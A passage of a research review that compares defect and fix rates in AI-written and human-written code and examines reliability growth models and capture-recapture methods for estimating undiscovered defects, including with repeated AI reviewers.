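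Xia and Miller had already made this correction, but their result for corrective changes may also depend on how commits are classified. When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data, the hazard ratio was 0.68 if they classified commits mainly by keywords and 1.37 if they used language models. Neither figure was significant. Keyword rules tend to label too many commits as bug fixes. For example, they classified a commit that began with "fix:" as corrective, although it only changed code style. Language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, while keyword rules agreed much less. After correction for labeling errors, bug fixes made up about 24% of the commits that changed each kind of code.

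Xia and Miller's method for sorting commits did very well when one of the two researchers checked 100 commits by hand, so it may not share the faults of simple keyword rules. Their data also run until May 2026 and include newer agents. Rahman and colleagues cite another study, by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, in which the odds of a follow-up fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests. The ratio of 1.49 is plausible but not settled, and a ratio below 1 is still possible.

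### More defects or faster discovery?

Even a perfectly measured fix rate would not tell us how many defects remain. While most defects are still hidden,

fixes per line per month ≈ hidden defects per line × share of them found and fixed per month.

If the fix rate is 1.5 times as high for AI-written code as for human-written code, the AI-written code could have 1.5 times as many defects, found equally fast, or three times as many, found half as fast. The calculation below starts with 100 hidden defects in human-written code and assumes that people find and fix them at a steady rate of 5% a month. The middle columns compare the total number of fixes up to each point with the total for the human-written code.

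| Defects in the same amount of AI-written code | Fix ratio at first | After 6 months | After 2 years | After 5 years | Defects still hidden after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, found equally fast | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 111 |
| 300, found half as fast | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 258 |
| 75, found twice as fast | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 41 |

After six months, the human-written code would still have 74 hidden defects, and the three kinds of AI-written code would have between 41 and 258. Yet the six-month fix ratios for all three kinds are well inside Xia and Miller's confidence interval. The ratios become clearly different only after a couple of years.

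Some evidence suggests that people find defects in AI-written code faster. In Xia and Miller's data, the gap between AI-written and human code opened in the first few weeks, and then the two curves ran roughly parallel. If people found defects in AI-written code more slowly, the gap should have kept growing. But the hazard ratio did not clearly differ before and after day 21.

Some early corrections may be part of finishing the original task. Devin's changes to its own code came a median of 2.8 days after the merge. Rahman and colleagues looked at 20 of these changes and judged that 14 continued the original work. But defects may stay hidden longer in code that nobody has read closely.

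Searching both kinds of code equally hard would remove the difference in how quickly defects are found. Xia and Miller did this for known patterns of flawed code by running scanners on both kinds. They found 1.14 times as many security weaknesses per line in AI-written code, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. Agents probably introduce more flaws of these known types, but well under three times as many. The ratio could be quite different for other defects, such as errors in a program's logic.

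### Problems that stay in the code

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, tracked individual issues instead of lines of code. They ran scanners before and after 302,600 commits by five AI coding tools in 6,299 projects and found 484,366 new issues. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project.

Code smells made up 89.3% of these issues. They are problems, such as unused variables, that make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure, so they don't count as defects here. Another 6.0% were errors that could make a program fail, and 4.7% were security issues. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether problems last longer in AI-written code than in human-written code.

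The share that survived hardly depended on age:

| Time since the AI tool introduced the issue | Share still present |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 22.8% |

If issues disappeared at a steady rate, the oldest group would have far fewer left. Perhaps developers remove most issues within weeks and then leave the rest alone. The method could also create part of this pattern, because Liu and colleagues searched every branch of each project, including side versions that developers may never have merged. An issue that existed only on an unmerged branch would look as if someone had removed it.

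The true survival rate is probably higher than 22.7%. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand, and their accuracy figures imply that 9 of the 54 issues marked as gone were still there, while 6 of the 45 marked as present were gone. If the same error rates hold for the whole collection, about a third of the issues survived.

The lifespan of individual defects varied widely. In the project Firecrawl, Devin passed an undefined variable to a function, which made the program fail whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed the defect after 42 days. In another project, Devin wrote a web request without a time limit in December 2024, so the program could wait forever if the server did not answer. Nobody had changed the line when Liu and colleagues checked.

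### Which code did AI write?

All these studies depend on labels, and much AI-written code has none. A developer who accepts a suggestion from Copilot or pastes in code from a chatbot usually leaves no trace in the project's history. Rahman and colleagues estimated that 5.5% of the pull requests in their human group showed signs of an AI author.

Hidden AI code makes the two groups look more alike. Suppose human code needs one fix per thousand lines, AI-written code needs r, and a share c of the supposedly human code is really AI-written. The "human" rate is then (1 − c) + c × r, so

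measured ratio = r / (1 − c + c × r).

With a measured ratio of 1.49 and 5.5% hidden AI code, the true ratio would be 1.53. With 30% hidden, it would be 1.89. The correction assumes that hidden AI code is as good as labeled AI code, which may be wrong, since a programmer who pastes in a few lines has probably looked at them. Code labeled as AI-written can also be human work. Rahman and colleagues checked 325 pull requests attributed to agents and found that agents alone had done the substantive work in 67% of them, people had done some of it in 22%, and people had done all of it in 6%.

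Unlabeled code is a bigger problem when counting vulnerabilities. Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* describes the lab's system for finding published vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced. The system finds the commit that fixed a vulnerability, traces the fixed lines back to the commit that added them, and checks that commit for an AI tool's signature. A language model then judges whether the commit caused the vulnerability.

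By 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had traced 78 cases to AI-written code from 46,831 security advisories. Only 24% of the advisories had a known fix, so the system could trace at most about 11,200, and the 78 cases are 0.7% of those. Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* that Claude Code alone accounted for over 4% of recent public commits on GitHub. Many published vulnerabilities are in code written before agents existed, and there has been little time to find vulnerabilities in agents' code, so the low share of cases does not show that AI-written code is unusually safe.

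Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports about 18 cases over seven months of 2025 and 56 in the first quarter of 2026, including 35 in March. This increase could have happened without the code getting worse, because the amount of AI-written code was growing, the older code had been in use for longer, and more people may have been looking for vulnerabilities.

Zhao guesses that the true total is five to ten times as high, or 400 to 700. The AI assistant OpenClaw illustrates the uncertainty. It has more than 300 security advisories and relies heavily on AI-written code, but the team could confirm only about 20 cases because OpenClaw's developers removed most of the signatures. If AI introduced most of the others, this project alone would account for a large part of Zhao's estimate.

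Tracing bug fixes to their origin has also produced evidence in favor of AI. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were less often linked than human ones to commits that later needed a fix. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, covered more than 60 million bug fixes by people. The last commit to the same file before each fix came from AI less often than expected from AI's share of all commits.

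These very large samples are evidence against the idea that AI-written code is generally worse. But the census left out fixes made by agents, which accounted for close to half of the bug-fix changes to agents' lines in Xia and Miller's data. Both studies also omit defects that nobody has fixed yet.

### How long do bugs last in human-written software?

Human-written software has a much longer record. Half of the repaired Linux kernel defects in Qu's data had lasted more than about eight months. If defects in AI-written code last as long, fewer than half of the eventual fixes will come in the first six months. A forecaster who has seen 40 fixes by then should expect at least 40 more. The kernel is only a rough guide, since defect lifetimes differed about fourfold between two parts of it.

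Repair records also leave out the defects that last longest. In the PROBE experiments, Paina and colleagues had AI agents search code from January 2025, before agents had written much of it. About 85 of every 100 problems the agents reported were real. At the maintainers' current pace, they would fix only 21 to 27 of those 85 within ten years, leaving more than two-thirds in place. Maintainers mostly fixed visible failures and behavior that did not match the description, while the agents more often found logical errors with subtle effects.

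Many of those errors may never do much harm, and maintainers may have knowingly left some unfixed. But any comparison based on fixes, including the ratio of 1.49, largely leaves out such defects. AI-written code could contain far more or far fewer of them than human code without much effect on its fix rate for years.

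## Can the pace of discovery so far tell how many defects remain?

Reliability growth models use the slowdown in defect discovery to estimate how many defects remain. Engineers have mostly used them to decide when a new release has been tested enough.

### Three classic curves

Jelinski and Moranda (1972), in *Software reliability Research*, proposed one of the earliest models. A program starts with N defects, all equally likely to cause a failure, and someone repairs each defect as soon as it causes one. Then

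failure rate = φ × (N − number of defects repaired so far),

where φ is the amount by which each repair lowers the rate. If N is 200 and φ is 0.1 failures a week, the program fails 20 times a week at first, 10 times a week after 100 repairs, and once in ten weeks when a single defect remains. The analyst knows neither number and looks for the pair that best explains the gaps between failures so far.

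Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, turned much the same idea into a smooth curve. Let a be the number of defects at the start and b the hazard, which is the same for every defect and never changes. Then

finds per week = b × (a − defects found so far).

Each find leaves fewer defects to discover, so the pace drops in proportion. Solving the equation gives

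expected finds by time t = a(1 − exp(−bt))

expected remainder = a exp(−bt).

Two equal periods are enough for a rough estimate. Let q be the share of hidden defects that stay hidden through one period. People find x1 = a(1 − q) defects in the first period and x2 = aq(1 − q) in the second. Dividing the second count by the first gives q = x2/x1, and putting that back into the first equation gives

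a = x1² / (x1 − x2).

Suppose a team finds 79 defects in the first five weeks of testing and 48 in the next five. The estimated total is 79²/(79 − 48), or about 201. The team has found 127, so about 74 are left. If the second count had been 60, the estimated total would be about 328, with 189 left. Finding 12 more defects would therefore have raised the estimated remainder by 115. If the second count had been 79 or more, there would be no sensible estimate.

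Chance alone can distort the estimate nearly as much. Even if the model were exactly right, six of the defects could easily have been found in the other period. Counts of 73 and 54 would give an estimate of 153 remaining defects, and counts of 85 and 42 would give 41.

In *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, Littlewood and Sofer explain why the estimated total, N, is so sensitive. In the model, the failure rate falls in a straight line as defects are repaired, reaching zero after N repairs. The data cover only the early part of that line, so a small error in its slope causes a large error in the estimate of N.

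Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, proposed a curve without a far end. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, describe the reasoning. Some defects cause failures much more often than others, and testers tend to find those first, so later repairs help less. In this model each repair lowers the failure rate by the same percentage, not by the same amount. If λ₀ is the rate at the start and θ sets the size of the percentage drop,

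expected finds by time t = (1/θ) × ln(λ₀θt + 1).

The logarithm keeps rising, though more and more slowly, so the model sets no limit on the total number of defects. It can only forecast how many defects people will find by a given date.

Both curves can pass exactly through the team's two counts. In the Goel-Okumoto version, people find about 9.5% of the remaining defects each week. In the Musa-Okumoto version, the team starts at 22 finds a week and each repair lowers the pace by 0.8%. If testing went on at the same intensity, the forecasts would be:

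| Time since testing began | Total finds, Goel-Okumoto | Total finds, Musa-Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 127 | 127 |
| 15 weeks | 156 | 162 |
| 1 year | 200 | 290 |
| 5 years | 201 | 480 |

The ten weeks of data don't favor either column. The columns differ little over the next five weeks, but after a year one team would have found 73 more defects and the other 163.

### What the curves assume

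The finite-total curves assume fixed code, constant effort, perfect repair, similar defects and representative use. AI agents that merge changes every day break the first two assumptions, and the other three were doubtful long before AI.

The models assume that no new code adds defects during the count. Suppose new code adds 10 hidden defects a week and people find 10% of all hidden defects each week. The number of hidden defects settles at 100, and people find 10 a week. Because the weekly count stays the same, the two-period formula divides by zero, even though only 100 defects are hidden.

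Alan Wood had a milder version of this problem at Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, where developers added features partway through testing. In *Software Reliability Growth Models*, Wood (1996) fitted one curve to the defects found before the addition and another to those found after it. He then estimated when each defect would have been found if all the code had been there from the start, and fitted a single curve to the adjusted times. This works for one large addition, but a project with daily merges would need hundreds of stages.

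A more practical approach is to group code into cohorts by the month it was merged and trace each defect back to the change that introduced it. New code then goes into a new cohort and doesn't change the old totals. Paina and colleagues did something similar when they counted only defects already present in January 2025. However, each cohort has far fewer discovered defects than the whole project, so chance affects the estimate more.

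**Constant effort.** The drop from 79 defects found in the first five weeks to 48 in the next five means little without a record of how much testing the team did. If it ran 500 hours of tests in the first period and 304 in the second, it found 0.158 defects per hour in both. The drop then came entirely from less testing and is no sign that defects are running out.

Wood's data show how much the choice of time measure matters. When he fitted one release using calendar weeks, he got no estimate until week 15. The estimates for that week and the next four were 457, 178, 125, 101 and 85 defects. When he used hours of processor time, the estimates for the same five weeks stayed between 48 and 52. The actual count, including defects found in the first year of use, was 51.

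Kuo, Huang and Lyu (2001) replace time in the model with the total testing effort spent so far. For AI agents, effort could be test runs or hours of search. But an hour of search by this year's AI model may find far more defects than an hour by last year's. A change-point model can account for this by letting the hazard jump on a known date, such as the day a team adopts a stronger AI reviewer. It needs enough finds after the jump to estimate the new hazard, so the forecaster has little usable data just after a sudden rise in AI search.

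Imperfect-debugging models drop the assumption of perfect repair and let repairs introduce new defects. If one repair in ten does so, and the new defects are as easy to find as the old ones, the discovery curve keeps exactly the same shape. In the worked example, people would still find 74 more defects, but only 67 of them would be in the code now. Later repairs would introduce the other seven. Discovery data alone cannot separate the two groups, so the share of faulty repairs has to be estimated another way, such as by auditing past fixes. New defects may also be harder to find because, as Wood notes, teams usually test a repair less thoroughly than the original code.

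The Jelinski-Moranda and Goel-Okumoto models assume that all defects are equally easy to find. Nagel and Skrivan tested this assumption in a 1982 NASA report, *Software reliability*, by running programs repeatedly on independently generated inputs and estimating each defect's failure rate. The rates varied widely, which, they wrote, "invalidates many of the popular software reliability models now in use". The logarithm of the programs' failure rate fell almost linearly with the number of repairs, as the Musa-Okumoto model assumes. *An experiment in software reliability*, a later NASA study of radar-tracking programs, found roughly the same pattern.

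Assuming that all defects are equally easy to find usually makes the estimate too low when they are not. Suppose a program has 100 easy defects and 200 hard ones, and each week people find 20% of the remaining easy defects and 1% of the remaining hard ones. They will find about 77 defects in the first five weeks and 31 in the next five. The two-period formula then estimates that 21 are left, when there are actually about 192. Discovery slowed because most of the easy defects had been found, but most of the hard ones remained.

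Some models allow defects to differ in how often they cause failures. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016), for example, makes each defect's failure rate a constant fraction of the previous defect's rate. But even a flexible model can only provide a guess about defects so hard to trigger that they have not affected the data.

**Representative use.** Musa and Ackerman recommend choosing tests in proportion to the operational profile to predict failures in actual use. But Wood found this impractical because Tandem's customers ran too many different configurations. *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025), a review of the research on the blog Shape of Code, points out that managers probably care more about finding many faults cheaply than about imitating customers.

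If developers keep rerunning the same tests, the growth curve goes flat once they have fixed every defect those tests can detect, however many others remain. Coding agents that keep working until every test passes reach this point before their code is merged. In the Wisconsin study, the agents' version of `make` passed all its tests but could still build little, so a growth curve fitted to those test results would have been useless.

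In a follow-up paper, *Software reliability growth models*, Wood (1997) named new code and uneven test efficiency as the main ways Tandem's practice departed from the models. Tandem kept using the models because they were easy to apply and the results seemed reasonable, though Wood worried about their accuracy.

### How the predictions turned out

Wood's 1996 report is unusually useful because it compares forecasts made from test data with what happened in the following year. He covered four releases and counted only defects serious enough to need a prompt solution. He rescaled the counts to protect confidential data, setting the number of defects testers found in release 1 to 100.

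| Release | Found in testing | Predicted to remain | Found in the first year of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 | 120 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 61 | 23 | 20 |
| 4 | 42 | 10 | 9 |

Three of the four predictions are close, but no single procedure worked for all four releases. The exception, release 2, was a preliminary version that very few customers used, so the missing defects may have had no chance to appear. Wood combined it with release 3, which was very similar, and his two-stage method then predicted 33 remaining defects, and 28 were found. He says he made such adjustments during testing, not in hindsight, but also that he examined release 2 because its prediction had been far too high. For release 4, he added test hours from other groups that were reporting many of the defects.

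The predictions were also much worse earlier in testing. Halfway through the 20 weeks of testing on release 1, testers had found 75 defects and the model estimated a total of 98. It therefore predicted 23 more, but testers found another 59. At week 10 of release 4, it predicted 55 more and they found 22. In one early fit to release 3, the estimated total was 5,000 when Wood entered the test time in hours and 400 when he entered it as a percentage of the plan, while the correct total was about 100. The estimates usually stabilized only after about 60% of the testing period.

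Even at the end of testing, the choice of curve made an enormous difference. These are the numbers of defects that different models predicted would remain in release 1, where customers and staff then found 34:

| Model | Predicted to remain |
|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto, S-shaped version | 2 |
| Yamada Rayleigh | 11 |
| Gompertz | 12 |
| Goel-Okumoto | 33 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 60 |
| Yamada exponential | 113 |
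| Pareto | 362 |

The first three models are S-shaped curves, which assume that discovery speeds up before it slows down. Wood's data did not have that shape, so he had good reason to distrust their low estimates. The other models' estimates still ranged from 33 to 362. The Musa-Okumoto figure is partly artificial because that model has no total, so Wood had to use a cut-off date from the Goel-Okumoto curve.

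Littlewood and Sofer found worse results for the Jelinski-Moranda model. If the gaps between failures show no tendency to grow, the model's best-fitting number of defects is infinite. In one real program, the estimate stayed infinite for the first 150 failures. In another, every estimate from the 25th failure onward implied that the last defect had just been repaired, but the program kept failing. The model was too optimistic about reliability in almost every data set they examined. Their own version averages over many plausible pairs of parameter values instead of using only the best-fitting pair, and it predicted better on all the data sets they tried.

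Software reliability growth models fit open-source bug data closely, but this is weak evidence that they can predict future bugs. Mičko, Chren and Rossi (2022), in *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*, fitted nine models to about 384,000 bug reports from 88 projects. On average, the models accounted for between 90% and 98% of the variation in the running totals. A running total can only rise, so almost any smooth rising curve will follow it closely. Mičko and colleagues did not test forecasts, but they mention an earlier study in which the Weibull model, a more flexible relative of Goel-Okumoto, had the best fit of the models compared and the worst predictions.

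Waiting for several models to produce the same estimate doesn't help much either. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) reports that models with similar assumptions often give different predictions from the same data, and that sometimes they all make the same wrong prediction. Nobody knows in advance which model will suit a particular project.

*Software Reliability Growth* (2015), from the US National Research Council's review of defense systems, concludes that the models have "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of software still in development, mainly because repairs introduce defects, so reliability does not improve steadily. It adds that reliability depends on the operational profile, which a curve based on time alone cannot represent. It recommends predicting defects from features of the code and its history, such as how much of it has changed recently. In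 one study it cites, a model based on which developers had worked together on the code located 58% of the failures in 20% of the files. This helps in deciding where to search, but it doesn't show how many defects remain. Ten years later, Shape of Code still found no model good enough to estimate how likely a program is to fail in an hour of operation.

Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, examines whether discovery has really begun to slow, a narrower question that matters for any estimate of the total. Huynh wrote a program that checks the shape of a fitted curve, including the points where discovery stops speeding up and begins to slow, or the reverse. In the main test, the program certified the shape of 169 of 174 valid curves, and all 169 certifications were correct.

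Getting the curve right proved much easier than identifying the process that produced the data. Huynh simulated 1,000 discovery histories in which the true answer was known. In 200 of them, a turning point lay at the edge of the observed period. A statistical method for inferring the number of turning points gave a single definite answer in 22 of these 200 cases, and 11 of those answers were wrong. This is not a general error rate, because it comes from one method tested on deliberately hard cases. But forecasters who want an early estimate often face the same difficulty when they judge whether the latest dip is the start of a lasting decline.

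In a real example from IBM, 46 failures occurred in 21 days. Huynh fitted a curve to the first 14 days, which had 30 failures, and found that discovery was still speeding up. The curve began to slow at about day 14.6, just after the fitted data ended. It predicted 19 failures for the last week, and 16 occurred. It also implied an eventual total of 99 failures, but that estimate depended on a slowdown not yet observed.

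### How far ahead can a curve be trusted?

No single curve can be justified in advance, so a forecaster can instead use what all reasonable curves have in common. *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (Miller, 1991) includes a method that Miller developed with Ariela Sofer. In its simplest useful form, the method assumes only that the failure rate keeps falling, and that it falls more and more slowly. It then gives the highest and lowest forecasts that fit those two conditions.

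For the team that found 79 defects and then 48, a rough upper forecast is that it keeps finding 48 every five weeks. A rough lower forecast is that the count drops by another 31, to 17, and then to zero. The team should therefore expect to find between 17 and 48 defects in the next five weeks, and allowing for chance would widen that range. The Goel-Okumoto forecast of 29 and the Musa-Okumoto forecast of 35 are both between 17 and 48. For the rest of the year, the range is 17 to about 400.

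The range narrows once discovery has slowed a great deal. In Musa and Ackerman's example, testers had seen 98 failures in 11 hours of processor time, and the estimated failure rate had dropped from 13 an hour to 0.85. The basic model, which has the same form as Goel-Okumoto, gave an eventual total of 105 failures, with a 95% confidence interval of 101 to 115. That interval holds only if the model is correct, so the real uncertainty is greater, but these testers are still in a much better position than a team whose pace has dropped by only 39%.

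A growth curve is worth using for a fixed release or cohort with a record of testing effort, once at least a few dozen defects have been found and the number found per hour of testing has clearly dropped. Wood's rule of thumb is that the estimated total should change by no more than 10% from week to week. A forecaster should also hide the last third of the data, fit the curve to the rest and see how well it predicts the hidden part. If it predicts that part poorly, a good fit to the whole history is no reason to trust it.

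A cautious limit is to forecast no further ahead than half the testing effort the team has already spent. The two curves in the worked example differ by only six finds over that stretch, and the IBM forecast was off by three. For a cohort that people have used and tested steadily for six months, the limit is about three months ahead. Wood's forecasts held for a year, but they came from nearly complete tests of whole releases, and he had to adjust the method along the way.

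The estimated total is less reliable than the short-term forecast. At best, it covers the defects that more of the same testing would eventually find, and it will probably be too low when some defects are much harder to find than others.

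## Can the overlap between reviewers reveal what all of them missed?

Capture-recapture needs only two reviewers who search the same code separately, whereas a growth curve needs a long record of discoveries made under steady conditions. Biologists use the method to count animals. In a column recommending it to security specialists, Geer (2015) explains it with frogs in a pond. Someone catches some frogs, marks them and releases them, then catches more and counts how many in the second catch are marked. If nearly all of them are, the pond probably holds few others.

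### Two reviewers and one formula

Suppose Ana finds 30 defects in a program, Ben finds 24, and 18 defects are on both lists. Together they have found 36. Ben found 18 of Ana's 30, or 60%. If he also found 60% of all the defects in the program, the total is 24 / 0.6 = 40, which leaves 4 that neither reviewer found.

In general, if the reviewers find n1 and n2 defects and m of them are the same,

estimated total = n1 × n2 / m.

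This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. The same assumption also gives the number of missing defects directly:

missed by both = found only by Ana × found only by Ben / found by both.

Here that is 12 × 6 / 18, or 4.

Short lists cause trouble. If Ana finds five defects, Ben finds four and they have none in common, the first formula divides by zero. Chapman's correction avoids this:

estimated total = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

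It gives 39.8 for the original lists, almost the same as before, and 29 for the short ones, which is little better than a guess.

The code must stay the same while both reviewers search it, and Ana's finds must not influence Ben's. The formula still works if Ana is a better reviewer than Ben. But it also assumes that all defects are equally easy to find, as Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) point out in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, and this assumption needs the most attention.

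### Easy and hard defects

Suppose a program has 100 defects. Each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding any one of 50 easy defects and a 10% chance of finding any one of 50 hard ones. On average:

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by each reviewer | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Found by both | 40.5 | 0.5 | 41 |
| Found by at least one | 49.5 | 9.5 | 59 |
| Missed by both | 0.5 | 40.5 | 41 |

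The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. The reviewers found 59 defects between them, so the estimate is that they missed 2. They actually missed 41. The reviewers never spoke to each other or saw each other's lists. Their lists overlap so much because both found nearly all the easy defects, and a large overlap implies a thorough search under the formula.

With more than two reviewers, an analyst can use estimators that account for some defects being harder to find than others. The two common ones rely on defects that only one or two reviewers found, since these are probably most like the defects that nobody found.

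The jackknife calculates how many of the defects found the team would have missed, on average, with one reviewer left out. In its simplest version, with five reviewers, it adds four times that number to the total found. Chao's estimator compares the number of defects that exactly one reviewer found with the number that exactly two found. If many defects were found once and few were found twice, many others were probably never found. The analyst squares the first count, divides by twice the second, and adds the result to the total found.

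Five reviewers like the two above would find about 70 of the 100 defects. Of these, 16 would be on only one reviewer's list and 4 on exactly two. The jackknife then estimates a total of 83 and Chao's estimator 102, both far better than 61. But if each reviewer had only a 1% chance of finding a hard defect, the five would find about 52 defects, and the estimates would be about 54 and 59. Neither estimator can account for many of the defects that reviewers almost never find, because so few of them appear on any list.

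### What happened in real inspections

Stephen Eick and colleagues brought capture-recapture to software inspections in 1992. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* explains that capture-recapture estimates can help a team decide whether to inspect a document again. Eick's team applied the method to 13 reviews of requirements and designs. But Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, note that nobody knew the true number of defects, so the reviews could not show how accurate the method was.

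Briand and colleagues could compare their estimates with the known number of defects. They used two experiments in which 12 and 13 professionals inspected requirements documents. Each of the four documents contained 15 to 29 defects that people had made while writing it or had discovered later, and that the experimenters had put back. The estimates tended to be too low. Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife, but found no model accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. They also tried to correct the estimates using the errors from earlier inspections, but ran into problems.

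They mention a much simpler rival method, asking the inspectors what share of the defects they think they found. In an earlier study, the median error of these guesses was zero, though individual guesses could be far off. Nobody can check the reasoning behind the guesses, but a formula that needs four inspectors should at least do better than asking them.

In *Estimating the number of components with defects*, Stringfellow, Andrews and colleagues report that capture-recapture worked "quite well" for estimating how many components of a program would have defects after release. A manager can use this number to plan support, but it is coarser than a defect count because a component with one hidden defect counts the same as one with fifty.

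### Planting defects to test the reviewers

A team can also estimate how many defects its reviewers miss by planting some and counting how many the reviewers find. Suppose it plants 50, and Ana and Ben together find 40, or 80%. If they are just as good at finding real defects, the 36 real ones they found are 80% of a total of 45, so they missed 9. With only 50 planted defects, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%, so they could have missed from 4 to 18.

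The planted defects also have to resemble the real ones. People tend to plant mistakes that both they and the reviewers can easily think of. Reusing defects from the project's own history, as in the experiments that Briand and colleagues analyzed, is better. But somebody eventually found those defects, so they too are probably easier to find than the ones still hidden.

For AI reviewers, the number of planted defects per file matters as well. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, had a model insert one, three, five or nine security flaws into files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens (word fragments), then asked five models to list every type of flaw present. These are the shares that Llama-3.3-70B, the best model overall, found in files written in C:

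| Flaws in the file | Share found |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 3 | 62% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 9 | 46% |

A team that planted one flaw per file would conclude that this model finds 94% of flaws, when it finds fewer than half in a file with many flaws. Some of the drop may be artificial, since the model that inserted the flaws may not always have inserted all nine. In Python files, the share of flaws that Llama found even rose, from 51% to 59%. The models are small and old, but in *MultiVulnBench*, Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues describe the same sharp drop in a set of 20,000 files and call it count bias.

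Count bias would make capture-recapture estimates badly wrong. If a file has nine flaws and two AI reviewers both stop after the same four obvious ones, their lists are identical and the estimate is that they missed none.

### Can one AI reviewer count as several?

An AI reviewer can search the same code again with no memory of its first search, but five runs of one model may not be equivalent to five reviewers.

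In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) tested how repeatable such runs are. They work at Snyk, which sells a static analysis tool. They ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript projects and compared the results with the 44 flaws that Snyk's tool reports. When a model found one of these flaws, it usually found it in all five runs (134 of 158 cases across the five configurations). Of the models' 161 other reports, 80 appeared in only one run.

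Capture-recapture can go wrong with both groups. Claude Opus 4.6 on its medium setting found the same 25 of the 44 flaws in every run. Because its lists overlap perfectly, the estimated number missed is zero, although it always missed the other 19. Among the other reports, 80 appeared once and 24 appeared twice, so Chao's estimator would add about 133 more. That estimate makes sense only if the one-off reports are real flaws, and many could be false alarms.

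A report that appears in every run can still be false. In one project, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that Snyk's tool had missed and that Tal and colleagues think is probably real. In another, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection in a function that only prints text and never uses a database.

Different models can also miss the same flaw. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) gave six models four WordPress plugins, each with a known vulnerability. They used five prompts and ran each combination of model, plugin and prompt three times. Depending on the model, all three runs gave the same result for 50% to 95% of combinations. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1, also had the most combinations in which all three runs missed the vulnerability. In 90 attempts, no model found the cross-site scripting flaw in one plugin,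 even though two of the prompts named the type of flaw to look for.

An experiment with planted defects shows how large the error can be. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) used 47 software design documents, each with a scripted conversation in which a developer and an AI agreed on the design. An AI agent removed three of the agreed decisions from each document, 141 in all. A Claude Opus reviewer then read each document once in each of three fresh sessions. It noticed 79 of the omissions in all three sessions, 19 in one or two, and 43 in none.

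On average, a run found 88 omissions, and two runs had about 82 in common. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of how many omissions two runs together missed is therefore less than one, but they actually missed about 47. Using all three runs improves the estimate very little. Farrag's totals imply that 11 omissions turned up in only one run and 8 in exactly two, so the jackknife and Chao's estimator both put the number missed at between 7 and 8, when it was actually 43.

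Those 43 omissions were not especially difficult to detect. When Farrag gave the same model the conversation as well as the document, it detected them in 110 of 129 attempts. The original reviewer had mostly missed them because it lacked the conversation, and running it again would not have provided it.

### False alarms and wrong matches

Capture-recapture also needs accurate lists. A false alarm makes one list longer but usually doesn't appear on the other, so it inflates the estimate. If Ben's list contained 6 false alarms as well as his 24 real defects, the estimate for Ana and Ben would rise from 40 to 30 × 30 / 18, or 50, even though the code had no more defects than before.

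Takamatsu and colleagues calculate the size of this error when one list is complete and correct. The estimate then equals the true number divided by the other list's precision, the share of its entries that are correct. Their example is an enormous AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared a text search for places where one file uses a part of another with a complete list from the compiled code. A simple search had a precision of 81.8%, so the estimate was 1.22 times the true number. The search found only 16% of the uses, but this did not affect the error.

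The team also has to decide whether two reports describe the same defect, which can be difficult. Ana may report a missing check, and Ben may report the crash it causes four functions later. If the team fails to match three of the 18 shared defects, the estimated number of missed defects rises from 4 to 9. If it instead wrongly matches two pairs of different defects, the estimate falls to 2.

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) measured how badly such mistakes can affect the result. The study is about the actions of AI agents instead of defects, but the analyst likewise has to estimate how many items are missing from all of several incomplete records. An independent counter kept the true total, so Theodoro could check whether each estimate's 95% interval contained it.

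In the early experiments, Theodoro simulated the missing records. When every action had an exact identification number, the interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. When the analysis matched records by what each action had done, the interval contained it 89% of the time for office tasks and 40% for computer infrastructure tasks. Defect reports have no shared identification numbers, so a team has to match them by description.

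Losing the same actions from several logs could do even more damage. Theodoro raised the logs' loss rate by a fifth for actions that left no visible trace in the system's final state, which cut the success rate to 19%. The intervals barely widened, so an analyst would have had no warning. When the logs lost actions in blocks of 12, the success rate was 56%. Two AI reviewers that skip the same long file would create a similar problem.

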